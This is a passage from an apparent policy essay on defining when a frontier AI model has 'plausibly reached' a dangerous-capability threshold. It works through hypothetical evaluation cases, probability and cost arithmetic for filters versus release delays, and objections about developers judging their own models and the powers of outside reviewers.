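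This situation is becoming more common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. But a less precise test can still be useful. The Decoder reports that METR's measurements became unreliable for models that can handle tasks longer than about 16 hours, though METR thought its tests could still identify a much more capable model. Such a coarse result could be enough to avoid a costly delay, even if it couldn't justify removing filters.

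Suppose nine of ten reviewers think a model is below the threshold. The tenth has written six pages arguing that the model could talk a novice through a laboratory step using photographs of the equipment, and she cites transcripts in which it did something similar. A majority vote would dismiss her argument. Under the proposed definition, the developer has to check whether its tests covered photographs. If they did and novices still failed, her argument is defeated, however confident she is. If they didn't, the finding that the model plausibly reached the threshold stands until someone runs the test. Cotra was in a somewhat similar position in November, when she argued from public documents that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Her argument deserved an answer based on its content, not on how many researchers disagreed.

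The third model does very well on every test, but nobody has tested one essential practical step. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model exceeds a threshold only if it has "all of [the] enabling capabilities" for the threat, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*. That rule is sensible if testers have shown that a capability is missing, but it would be a mistake to presume that one is missing because nobody has tested for it.

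Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being able to manage all the other steps, and experts put its chance of managing the untested one between 5% and 60%, regardless of whether it can manage the others. The chance that it can manage the whole attack is then between 4.5% and 54%. Both figures are above the 1% cut-off for filters, but only the higher one is above the 20% cut-off for a delay, so the developer should test that step first. If nobody can test it safely, even with a harmless stand-in, the filters may have to stay.

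The last case is a model that the developer cleared a year ago and has now connected to new tools. The weights are the same, but the old determination covered only the tools that testers used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able to attack well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Four weeks after the model's release, OpenAI (2026) added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after six months' worth of gradual improvements, but a single new tool can matter more.

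A determination should therefore list the tools and access it covers. When these change, the developer needs to retest only the steps that the change could affect. Giving Model M a calendar tool wouldn't require retesting, but giving it a camera to watch a novice work would.

The table compares the definitions on these cases and two easier ones. "Yes" means that the model counts as having plausibly reached the threshold.

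| Case | Proposed definition | Not ruled out (strict) | Probability above 10% | Expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter from 2010 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Essential step failed in adequate tests | No | Yes | Usually no | Probably no |
| Saturated benchmark only | Yes, until tested | Yes | Depends on the starting estimate | Depends on the panel |
| One expert's detailed argument | Yes, if the tests missed her point | Yes | Depends on the weight she gets | No |
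| Essential step untested | Yes, until tested | Yes | Depends on the estimate for that step | Depends on the panel |
| Old model with new tools | Yes, if they affect a step that held it back | Yes | Needs a new estimate | Needs a new vote |

### Objections

Developers would often have to act on models that turn out to be harmless. If one flagged model in ten is over the threshold, filters on all ten cost $200 million at Model M's prices and avert a loss of $2 billion, so the filters are worth their cost despite nine false alarms. Delaying all ten would cost $4 billion to avert the same loss. The objection therefore holds against any policy that automatically imposes a long delay.

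"Adequate" and "admissible" are also vague, arguably as vague as "plausibly". A developer can make them exact before it sees the results by publishing its list of readings, its elicitation methods and the result that would defeat the account.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers use safety cases to explain how they have followed the more subjective parts of their frameworks, because others can more easily find the weak points in an explicit argument. Pistillo would go further and have standards bodies define the precursor skills. An international standard usually takes about three years, so he suggests starting with whatever companies can already agree on. To test whether the definition is clear enough, the developer can give the same evidence to three outside reviewers who work separately. If they disagree about whether the model has plausibly reached the threshold,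 the definition needs clearer wording.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company shouldn't judge its own model. Outside review is still fairly weak. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's policy sets better terms for the reviews it requires. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

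Companies disagree about how much power an outside judge should have. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares two proposals from this year. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one that failed its tests. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs doesn't exist yet.

Until it does, companies could give reviewers a smaller power. A reviewer with access to the evidence could declare that a model has plausibly reached a threshold, and the company could lift the safeguards only after the reviewer confirmed that the published conditions were met. The company would still make the determination, but it couldn't end the inquiry alone. Because reviewers wouldn't pay for the safeguards, they might be too cautious, so this power should cover only the less burdensome ones.

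Finally, competitors may not follow, which is a serious argument against a long delay by a single company. Anthropic's current policy reflects this. Besides its promise about having a clear lead, the company commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. But filters and a published statement won't put a company far behind. Competitors' behaviour can also be a reason to do less about a danger without being a reason to deny it. A company that goes ahead because its rivals will can still report that its model has plausibly reached the threshold, and governments would need that information to apply the same rules to everyone.
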